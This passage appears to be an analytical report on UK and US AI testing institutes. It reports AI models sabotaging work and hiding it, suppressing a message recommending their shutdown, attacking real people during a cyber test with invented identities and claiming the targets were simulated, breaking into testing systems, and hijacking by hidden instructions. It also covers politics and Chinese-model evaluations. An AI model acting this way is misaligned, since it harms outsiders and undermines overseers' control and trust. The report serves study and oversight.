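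Mythos Preview was also more likely to hide what it was doing. In 65% of the cases where it continued and the earlier record included reasoning about sabotage, it discussed the sabotage in its reasoning but presented the work as harmless in its output. The share was 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and AISI doesn't know why Mythos Preview's was so much higher.

This result is more alarming, but it is less direct evidence about real use. A model may rarely take over work that another model has begun to sabotage, although this could happen in a company where several models share the work. No one knows whether a model that continues sabotage is also more likely to start it.

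### What makes models act against instructions

Researchers who keep adjusting a scenario can often get a model to misbehave eventually, but it is then hard to tell why it did. A model that deletes a message recommending its shutdown may be protecting itself, or it may have misunderstood an unclear instruction. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, tried to separate such explanations by changing one feature of the situation at a time and measuring how often the behavior occurred.

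In the study, the AISI team placed 23 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, ranging from Claude 3.5 Haiku to GPT-5.2, in 11 simulated workplaces. In one, an assistant chooses which messages a chief executive should see, and one message recommends discontinuing the assistant. The assistant misbehaves if it suppresses that message.

The team varied 12 features of these scenes independently and at random. They called six of them strategic, because they should matter to an agent pursuing goals of its own: whether it has a stated goal, for example, or whether anyone threatens to replace it. The other six included the date and the wording of instructions. After 628,653 runs, they fitted this equation:

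P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / [1 + exp(−*b* − *c*₁(*F*₁) − … − *c*₁₂(*F*₁₂))]

Here *F*₁ to *F*₁₂ are the settings of the 12 features, each *c* measures how much a setting raises or lowers the odds of misbehavior, and *b* is a baseline for the model and the workplace. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Multiplying them by 1.5 turns a 2% rate into about 3% and a 50% rate into 60%.

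Strategic features accounted for slightly over half of the explained variation. For most of the 17 models with clear enough data, the share was between 30% and 70%. Giving the model a goal raised the odds of misbehavior by a factor of roughly 1.5, as did setting its goals against those of the humans. When either feature had a large effect, it increased misbehavior 92% of the time. Models misbehaved less when told to avoid actions humans would disapprove of, or to consult a human when unsure.

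The models were about as likely to misbehave whether or not doing so would achieve anything. This is some evidence against the models having worked out how to achieve their goals, though the researchers note that they had often made this feature less obvious than the others.

More capable models reacted more strongly to a conflict of goals, especially the newest Claude models. In one scenario, a user asked for an email opposing a purchase, and when there was a conflict, these models often asked for clarification instead of sending it. The study counted this as misbehavior because the decision was urgent, but it could also be seen as caution, so the stronger reaction may be less worrying than it sounds.

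A more basic limit is that the researchers typically saw no misbehavior in their first versions of the scenes and had to rework them until some appeared. They tested each change on randomly chosen models and settings, and they registered their research questions in advance. Even with these precautions, the study doesn't show how often any of the 23 models misbehaves in a real office.

AISI's summary for general readers, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, makes a slightly stronger claim than the paper. It says the results support the view that earlier cases of models misbehaving partly reflected "genuine misalignment". Järviniemi and colleagues deliberately avoided the term "misaligned behaviour" in the paper because their observations often had other plausible explanations, so the paper's wording is safer to rely on.

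### The incident of July 2026

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An AI agent in a hacking test had been acting on the live internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, then read through all the runs. The test had used seven models in 122 runs, and in 10 of them agents had gone beyond the task and acted against real people or organizations.

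AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 were part of one Mythos 5 agent's sustained attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent used invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting the code. It also contacted other people directly and left messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

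AISI had created the conditions for this by giving the agents open internet access and switching off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, to see the most the models could do. In some runs it had also set the task up wrongly, so the agent concluded it couldn't succeed within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had told them whether they could deceive anyone.

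These conditions limit what the incident shows about models in public use. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* quotes Anthropic as saying the set-up was not representative of its production models, and OpenAI as saying much the same. AISI agrees that the models it tested, as configured, are not commercially available. A filter in a commercial product might have blocked the attack, but it would not have removed whatever led the agent to deceive a stranger to finish a task.

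#### What did the agent think it was doing?

On 23 October AISI (2026) published a follow-up investigation of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the test in simulation and reran it. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The team found similar behaviour in other developers' models, although it was most prominent in Mythos 5.

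Here, suspicion of being tested seems to have served as an excuse for bad behavior, whereas testers usually worry that it will make a model behave too well. In July the suspicion was also wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real. If they are right, a developer can't dismiss a bad result just because the model thought it was being tested.

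On the same day, Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs and that those actions affected real people and organizations. AISI had already reported, on 28 September, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

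#### The pause, and what it says about AISI

AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, a week after discovering it. It named both models and published a technical report, which Out-Law News says is 35 pages long. It also told GitHub, which hosts the software project, contacted others who were affected, and said it intended to have METR, a nonprofit tester, carry out an independent review. Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed their own incidents just before, and some commentators wondered whether those disclosures were stunts to show off powerful products. AISI has no product to promote, and although an alarming finding might help it win funding, this one came with an embarrassing account of its own mistakes.

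AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its testing about two months later. Its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that AISI had by then tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests while they run, and reassessed how it designs them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work.

AISI deserves credit for reporting the incident quickly and in detail, but its judgment beforehand was worse. The agents had been acting on the open internet since 25 July. Nobody was watching the test itself, and AISI noticed on 28 July only because of general security monitoring. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as the models improved.

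AISI also had a warning from the cheating study, which it published four days before the incident began. A model in that study faced an impossible task because of a set-up error. It used the open internet to run code on an outside service and tried to break into AISI's testing systems. AISI said it had since made its own systems more secure, but this did nothing to protect people outside AISI. AISI later called open internet access common practice among testers, which may be true, but CAISI had announced limits on it in late 2025 to stop models from looking up answers. The same limits would have made the July attack much harder.

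### Which results could an outsider reproduce?

The propensity study is the easiest to check because Järviniemi and colleagues released their code and transcripts. A skeptic can redo the statistics without paying for new runs, or buy access to the models that are still available and repeat part of the experiment.

An outsider could build something close to the sabotage tests, because Petri is public and Souly and colleagues describe their scenarios in detail. An exact repeat would be harder because outsiders lack the pre-release snapshots, the internal records of AISI staff's coding sessions, and the access AISI had to the Claude models' full reasoning.

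The cheating rates are harder still to check. Anyone can set hacking challenges for a released model and count how often it breaks the rules, but AISI's post doesn't mention releasing its tasks or transcripts, so an outsider would be measuring something slightly different. CAISI's figures come from public benchmarks, Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, but readers of Hamin and Edelman's overview don't know which models to run. CAISI encourages testers to share transcripts, and it learned from other testers' published transcripts that they were running SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while its own tests allowed access.

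Nobody should repeat the July incident on the live internet, but other testers could simulate it, as AISI did. AISI's account of the original events also has outside support. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service, and Anthropic accepted the account despite having a strong incentive to dispute it.

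## How much control does the White House have over the US center?

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, serves in President Trump's cabinet, and no statute sets out the center's duties. The president therefore has almost complete formal control over it. His officials can change who works at CAISI, what it studies, what it publishes and whether anyone acts on its results. They could also change the results themselves, which would most harm the people who rely on them.

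The main events below are labeled "official" if the administration announced or confirmed them, and "unnamed sources" if journalists reported them citing people they did not identify.

| Date | Event | What it affected | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Lutnick renames the center and redefines its task | Subject matter | Official |
| April 2026 | The administration drops Collin Burns as director after four days and appoints Chris Fall | Staff | Fall's appointment is official; the White House's part in removing Burns rests on unnamed sources |
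| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 gives classified cyber testing to security agencies | Subject matter, publication | Official |
| June 2026 | Officials tell CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments | Publication | Unnamed sources |
| 12–30 June 2026 | The Commerce Department restricts Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Use of results | The restrictions are official; CAISI's small part in them rests on press reports |
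| 20 July 2026 | Fall resigns | Staff | Official, with no reason given |
| September–October 2026 | The center takes its "Super Intelligence" name | Apparently only the name | Official |
| October–November 2026 | Officials ask senior staff to report to the White House | Staff | Unnamed sources |

### A new task and a run of directors

Lutnick presented the 2025 name change as a break with the past. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in a statement quoted in Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). He added that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" in commercial AI. A tester told to enhance the products it evaluates has a conflict of interest, at least in principle. But the center remained interested in misbehavior, publishing its work on cheating five months later.

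In April 2026 the administration picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. According to Transformer, the White House removed him four days into his tenure, and observers attributed this partly to its antipathy toward Anthropic. Earlier that year the administration had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". A Chinese news article, 张's *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数*, attributes the Anthropic explanation to the *Washington Post*, which cited people familiar with the matter.

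Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), published by the conservative news site The Daily Signal, gives a milder account, in which Burns was still onboarding when the Commerce Department selected Chris Fall instead. The site's April story first said that Burns would leave CAISI, but the site later withdrew that statement. So it isn't clear whether Burns had formally taken up the post, or whether the White House or the department made the decision. In all the accounts, the administration abandoned its own choice in less than a week.

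None of these accounts suggests that the administration objected to Burns out of concern that a tester whose director recently worked for Anthropic might go easy on the company. That was a respectable reason to hesitate, though it would be odd to apply it only to Burns, since the center's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to work at OpenAI.

Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned on 20 July, about three months after his appointment. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure but gave no reason, and a Trump spokesperson declined to comment (Quartz, 2026). An unnamed Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. The Commerce Department expected to announce a permanent director "in the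 coming weeks", but ABC News reported in November that the center still didn't have one.

Fall may simply have finished a temporary job. But the administration used its power over the center's leadership very quickly in Burns's case, and apparently for a political reason. Staff who saw this have some reason to wonder what might happen to them after an unwelcome report, even if nobody has threatened them.

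### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", that set up a new way for the government to review advanced models. Its central provisions bypass CAISI. As Budd (2026) and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describe it, the process works like this:

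- The Treasury secretary and the directors of two security agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks.
- They set a score above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models meet it.
- Developers who take part, which is voluntary, give the government a covered model up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners" such as infrastructure companies.
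- The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objected that the same official helps set the standard and then makes the final decision under it, and that no qualified outsider can catch mistakes. The order doesn't provide for surprise rechecks like Gujarat's, and nobody can arrange them informally because the tests are secret.

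The public cannot see the rules of the review either. The order required the government to finish the framework by 1 August, and a White House official told Semafor that it had done so. The White House would not say whether it planned to release the framework. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that the framework is not being published and that only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, will know the details. A model could go through this review without the public learning what the government tested, what score it required or how the model performed.

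The order left CAISI with some of its work. It concerns cyber capabilities, so it did not reassign the study of misaligned behavior. CAISI also kept a part in the new system, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), though its exact role is not public. But the order moved the most sensitive testing toward agencies that usually work in secret, and some officials complained that it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

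### The halt on publication

A week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story, whose unnamed sources described the halt as a pause while the government put the order into effect. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, a White House official, was among those who gave the instruction. CAISI would keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

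The White House didn't confirm or deny any of this. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the *Journal* only that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". Several later accounts treat the halt as fact, but not all of them are independent evidence. Senator Ted Budd and Representative Ro Khanna both wrote to the administration about it, citing the *Journal*. An Associated Press story on ABC News in November is better evidence, because it still described the center as having stopped publishing its research.

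Despite the halt, CAISI continued to issue some reports on Chinese models, including a joint one with AISI in July. The halt's scope is uncertain, because the *Journal*'s sources referred to reports on model reviews and AP to research in general. If the narrower description is right, CAISI could still publish on testing methods, as it did with its work on cheating.

The administration's best argument for the halt is that a detailed report on what a model can do may help people who want to misuse it. The instruction came as concern grew that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could assist with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A short pause while several agencies agree on what is safe to release would be reasonable.

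The argument does not justify everything that followed. CAISI could have published its conclusions without the dangerous details, and security is a poor reason for withholding reports of misaligned behavior. The joint report in July covered the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, so the administration evidently considered some findings of this kind safe to release. If the pause was meant to last only until the review framework was ready, the reason for it seems to have ended in August.

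People interested in misaligned behavior perhaps lost little information, because CAISI had published little about it and hadn't named the models that cheated. The larger loss is that, while the halt lasts, the lack of a reported problem with an American model is no reassurance, because CAISI isn't publishing warnings.

#### A Republican asks for the reports back

Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote on 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He supported the administration's aim of protecting infrastructure and praised the NSA's expertise. He asked them to let CAISI continue its work alongside the security agencies and "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published".

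His reasons were mostly about competition. He argued that published evaluations help American researchers and developers build better tests, and that CAISI's reports on the security flaws of DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He did not ask for more reports on misconduct by American models. Still, a senator from the president's party had little to gain by questioning the halt, so his letter is good evidence that the objection to it isn't merely partisan.

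Budd addressed the letter to two White House officials and only copied in Lutnick, whose department runs CAISI. He evidently thought the decision was up to the White House officials.

In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick to justify the changes of director, the removal of documents about testing agreements from CAISI's website, and the block on its assessments. He asked for answers by 1 September. Khanna overstates the evidence when he writes that the White House "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall, since Fall resigned, as he correctly says earlier in the letter.

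### Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In the same month as the halt, the administration took its strongest action yet against an AI model, and CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, which had safeguards meant to stop it from helping users with cyberattacks, and the more advanced Mythos 5. On the evening of 12 June, the government ordered the company to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic had to switch the models off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

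The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter, seen by Reuters, cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* adds that Amazon and five other companies had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the letter gave no specifics. It said it had seen the technique find only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

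This was a technical dispute about a released model, the kind a state tester exists to settle. Transformer reported that CAISI appeared to have tested the model days before it went offline and that Fall had received a briefing on the model's abilities. But in Transformer's account, the decision resulted from business leaders and officials competing to influence the president. They included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, former AI adviser David Sacks and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick.

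Other reporting is consistent with this account. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Amazon took its concerns to Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing, while Fall held technical meetings in Washington. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary for export controls, told a House committee that the restrictions had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). His testimony doesn't settle what CAISI contributed, because CAISI is also part of Commerce and Lutnick could have consulted it without involving another agency.

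The center had a clearer role in the models' return. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that in late June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again, on the grounds that appropriate safeguards were in place. The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, and the center had tested it. The filter blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's post *Redeploying Fable 5*. Anthropic said the center's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

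If that is a fair summary, CAISI's experts thought well of the safeguards whose supposed failure had helped to trigger the restrictions. Such a finding would embarrass the department they work for, which would make it more believable. But it reached the public through Anthropic, which had the most to gain from it. Readers can't tell what CAISI tested, how long it spent or what reservations it had. The halt on publication therefore made the result less credible, even though it favored an American company.

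OpenAI went through something similar with GPT-5.6. The government asked it to restrict the model to vetted partners at first, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), and Transformer reported that CAISI was only peripherally involved there too. Transformer also reported that the system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, which developers publish with their models, listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI.

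CAISI therefore had little say in what the government did, even though it was part of the government. This doesn't count directly against its findings, because a tester can be accurate even when officials ignore it.

### Closer to the president

On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Within two weeks the press was using the center's new name. The first name change had altered the center's work, but there is no sign that this second one did.

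A more important change may also have been under way. On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to Reuters' summary of the story, a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes AI decisions. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier.

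That would mean the invitation came in about April, when Burns lost his post. It would also mean Cairncross was already helping to run CAISI when he reportedly told it to stop publishing. The account is plausible and would explain why Budd wrote to these two men in June, but its only source is one unnamed official.

AP's November story relied on different sources, two former government officials who said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer AP's specific questions. The two reports may describe the same arrangement at different stages. The other report relied on current officials, who defended the move, so the two support each other better than two leaks from the same group would.

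The administration's supporters say that closeness to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The Mythos affair lends their argument some support, because business leaders and rival officials dominated the discussion, and testers whose boss had regular access to the decision-makers might have got a technical judgment heard. In November, though, ABC News reported no increase in the center's funding.

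Critics told AP that the White House might politicize the center's decisions, and that its findings "could be altered or muted" to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such jobs. The concern about pleasing industry is reasonable, since Trump asked AI companies in September for "tremendous self-policing" and his administration has not said how it will monitor them. But pressure from this White House would not always favor developers. It has had bad relations with Anthropic for much of 2026, so it is as reasonable to suspect that a report on Anthropic is too harsh as that a report on a favored company is too lenient.

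Authority over AI policy is also divided among senior administration officials. Axios reported in June that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI policy, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. In October Trump put a third official, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, in charge of coordinating AI policy across the government. If the center's senior staff answer informally to one side in such a dispute, officials may use the center's technical findings to argue against each other.

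### Has anyone changed a result?

No evidence has emerged that an official altered a CAISI finding. The critics in AP's story described something that might happen. The former officials who spoke to AP described a new reporting line, and the *Journal*'s sources described an instruction not to publish. Neither outlet reported these sources as saying that anyone rewrote a report, changed a score or told staff what to conclude.

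Khanna's letter contains the nearest thing to an exception. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and censorship, and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". Citing press reports, Khanna wrote that the center had stopped including such findings in its latest evaluations of Chinese models. He asked Lutnick whether the center would test for propaganda and censorship in future.

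Leaving out a subject can mislead readers almost as badly as falsifying findings about it, but this case is weak evidence of interference. Khanna did not say who made the decision, or whether CAISI ran the tests and withheld the results or never ran them. This White House also has no obvious reason to protect Chinese models from a charge of spreading propaganda. A small staff with urgent cyber testing to do might have dropped the subject without being ordered to.

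The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because people usually discover that someone has changed a report by comparing it with a draft, the underlying data or another tester's result, and there have been few reports to compare since June. But AISI also worked on the July assessment of Kimi K3, and its staff would probably have noticed if someone in Washington had changed the conclusions. No such partner could vouch for CAISI's reported conclusions about Fable 5's safeguards.

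## Are the US center's reports on Chinese models fair?

If political pressure has ever shaped CAISI's results, it most likely did so in the reports on Chinese models. The administration wants American AI to beat Chinese AI, and it ordered the center to study the competition. These reports are also the easiest to check, because DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run the models CAISI tested.

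### The DeepSeek report

CAISI published its first long report of this kind on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the center compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it built with universities and other federal agencies.

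| What CAISI measured | Main result |
|---|---|
| Performance | The best US model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark |
| Cost | One US model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance |
| Hijacking of agents | R1-0528 was 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow an attacker's instructions |
| Harmful requests | With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests and the US models 8% |
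| Chinese government narratives | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading ones as US models did |

In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. This is a security flaw more than a sign of misalignment, because the harmful goal comes from the attacker.

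The performance gap varied widely between benchmarks. In December, CAISI published a table with scores for six of the seven models. On CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known security flaws, the best US model solved 66.7% of the tasks and V3.1 solved 36.7%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, they scored 90.2% and 89.0% respectively. V3.1 beat Opus 4 on three of the eight benchmarks in the table. It also beat gpt-oss, the only American model in the group with open weights, on six.

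Lutnick's statement, which NIST placed above the findings, was much less measured. He said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's scores support "far behind" for hacking but not for general knowledge. They can't support a claim about foreign AI in general, because CAISI had tested models from only one Chinese company. The technical summary said only that DeepSeek's shortcomings "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security.

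### Results the administration might not have liked

CAISI probably would not have published some of its later findings if it were skewing its results to please Lutnick. In its December evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, it reported that the model beat GPT-5 on a set of math problems, 93.1% to 91.8%. It also described the model as highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

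The finding on cost changed too. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, the model was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American alternative, on five of seven benchmarks. It ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a mixed review. It describes GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The model resisted every publicly available hijacking attack CAISI tried, and it refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, even when CAISI used a jailbreak. But it never refused any of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did.

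CAISI also tried to test GLM-5.2 under favorable conditions. It used Z.ai's recommended settings and, for the math tests, Z.ai's prompt, without which the scores were 5–10% lower. It repeated two of Z.ai's published tests and got the same results, so it is unlikely that a faulty set-up lowered the model's scores.

CAISI's report on V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, contradicted DeepSeek more directly. DeepSeek's figures put the model level with American models about two months old, but CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

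The two disagreed mainly because they used different tests. V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, not far below GPT-5.5's 96%. On three tests that DeepSeek had not reported, the gap was much wider:

| Test | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another programming language) | 44% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 71% |

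CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, which would answer the suspicion that it chose them because DeepSeek did badly on them. A dated public list would be better proof than its word. PortBench is private, so outsiders can't repeat it. Keeping it private stops developers from training on the tasks, but readers must trust CAISI on one of the results that hurt DeepSeek most. The hacking challenges, however, are public, and the ARC Prize Foundation, not CAISI, built the reasoning test.

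### What critics object to

The choice of American comparison models matters most for cost. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the cheaper American model in the 2025 report as GPT-5-mini, a small, low-priced model. For V4 Pro, CAISI excluded American models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token (the unit of text that developers charge for), which left only GPT-5.4 mini.

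That is a sensible way to find out whether an American product offers similar performance for the money, but it doesn't show how expensive the leading American models are. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares V4 Pro with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on hacking tasks that both solved every time, and reports an average cost per task of $0.28 for V4 Pro and $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Both institutes' figures can be right, but a reader who saw only CAISI's would not guess that V4 Pro could be about 45 times cheaper than a well-known American model.

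Crypto News Navigator's *The US government labels DeepSeek a national security risk* reports other complaints about the 2025 study: that CAISI left out newer and cheaper DeepSeek versions, ignored that people can run the models on their own machines, and had a political motive. The first complaint is reasonable, but any report on a fast-moving company goes out of date quickly, and CAISI did publish a more favorable cost comparison seven months later. The second is weaker because running a private copy keeps a company's data off DeepSeek's servers but doesn't stop an attacker from hijacking the model.

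A better objection is that CAISI compares hosted models with local ones. For its GLM-5.2 report, it downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own cloud servers, without any filters that a hosting company might add, but it tested the American models' safeguards with the developers' filters on. CAISI acknowledges that results from Z.ai's own service might differ, especially for security and safeguards, so the comparison may be unfair for a customer who uses that service.

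CAISI switched the American models' filters off when it measured ability and left them on when it tested safeguards. Both choices helped the American models. Each is defensible by itself, because a test of ability should find a model's best performance and a test of safeguards should examine what the public can use. An open-weight model also has no outside filter once someone downloads it. CAISI could have made the Chinese models look worse by stripping out their trained refusals, but it didn't.

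A small outside audit supports the decision to avoid hosted versions. Anzen Research tested Kimi K3 in two configurations and found that the model's rate of misaligned behavior was several times higher in one than in the other. Some of the refusal figures partly measured the hosting company's filters rather than the model. A tester who used only the developer's service could easily have mistaken the effect of the filters for the model's own refusals.

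#### Testing for propaganda

The AI Action Plan required CAISI to count how often a model repeats the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, which few testers outside a rival government would do. The headline figure of "four times as many" sounds worse than the underlying rates. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated the narratives 5% of the time in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for the American models, so the difference in English was about twofold.

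Winsome Marketing complained that CAISI hadn't explained how it decided which narratives were inaccurate. CAISI refers readers to a chapter of the full report for its method, so the complaint seems mistaken. A stronger criticism is that CAISI built the test around the Chinese government's talking points. American models were likely to do well on it, and CAISI has published no equivalent test of how often they repeat the US government's talking points.

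The best reply is that the result is still useful to someone who wants reliable answers about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square. CAISI ran the models from their weights, so a company that hosts its own copy would get the same behavior. The center also seems to have dropped the subject, as Khanna complained. Its reports on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no such test.

### Do other testers find the same gap?

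CAISI's estimates of how far China lags are the easiest of its conclusions to compare with other people's. To make them, it borrows a method from school exams called item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability *θᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty *δⱼ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

P(model *i* solves task *j*) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*))]

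CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. It then converts the abilities to a scale on which every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. The lag is roughly the time since an American model first reached V4 Pro's score.

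AISI calculated its own gap in July 2026 and got four to seven months. That looks shorter than CAISI's eight, but the two numbers measure different things. CAISI compared Chinese models with American ones in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and math. AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones, and only in hacking. The labels hardly matter in practice, because the open models that AISI tested were both Chinese and the closed ones it compared them with were American. The choice of skills matters much more:

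| Chinese model | Tester | Skills | Similar US model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

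CAISI and AISI both tested GLM-5.2 on similar skills and matched it to the same American model, Opus 4.6, though they used mostly different tasks. CAISI's estimate was no less favorable to China than AISI's. AISI's range even slightly overstates V4 Pro's ability. In the simulated network attacks, V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking.

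Britain also has less reason than the United States to disparage Chinese models. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that a ban on them would most hurt British firms that can't afford the largest American developers' prices. AISI's agreement with CAISI is therefore better evidence than a second American report would be. But the two institutes are not entirely independent, because CAISI runs many of its tests with AISI's open-source software, Inspect. Both could also misjudge models that need a lot of computing time, because both cap how much text a model may process in a test, and AISI has found that raising such caps changes the abilities it measures.

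The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes an evaluation in which GLM-5.2 was also a few months behind the best American models in capability and much further behind in safety.

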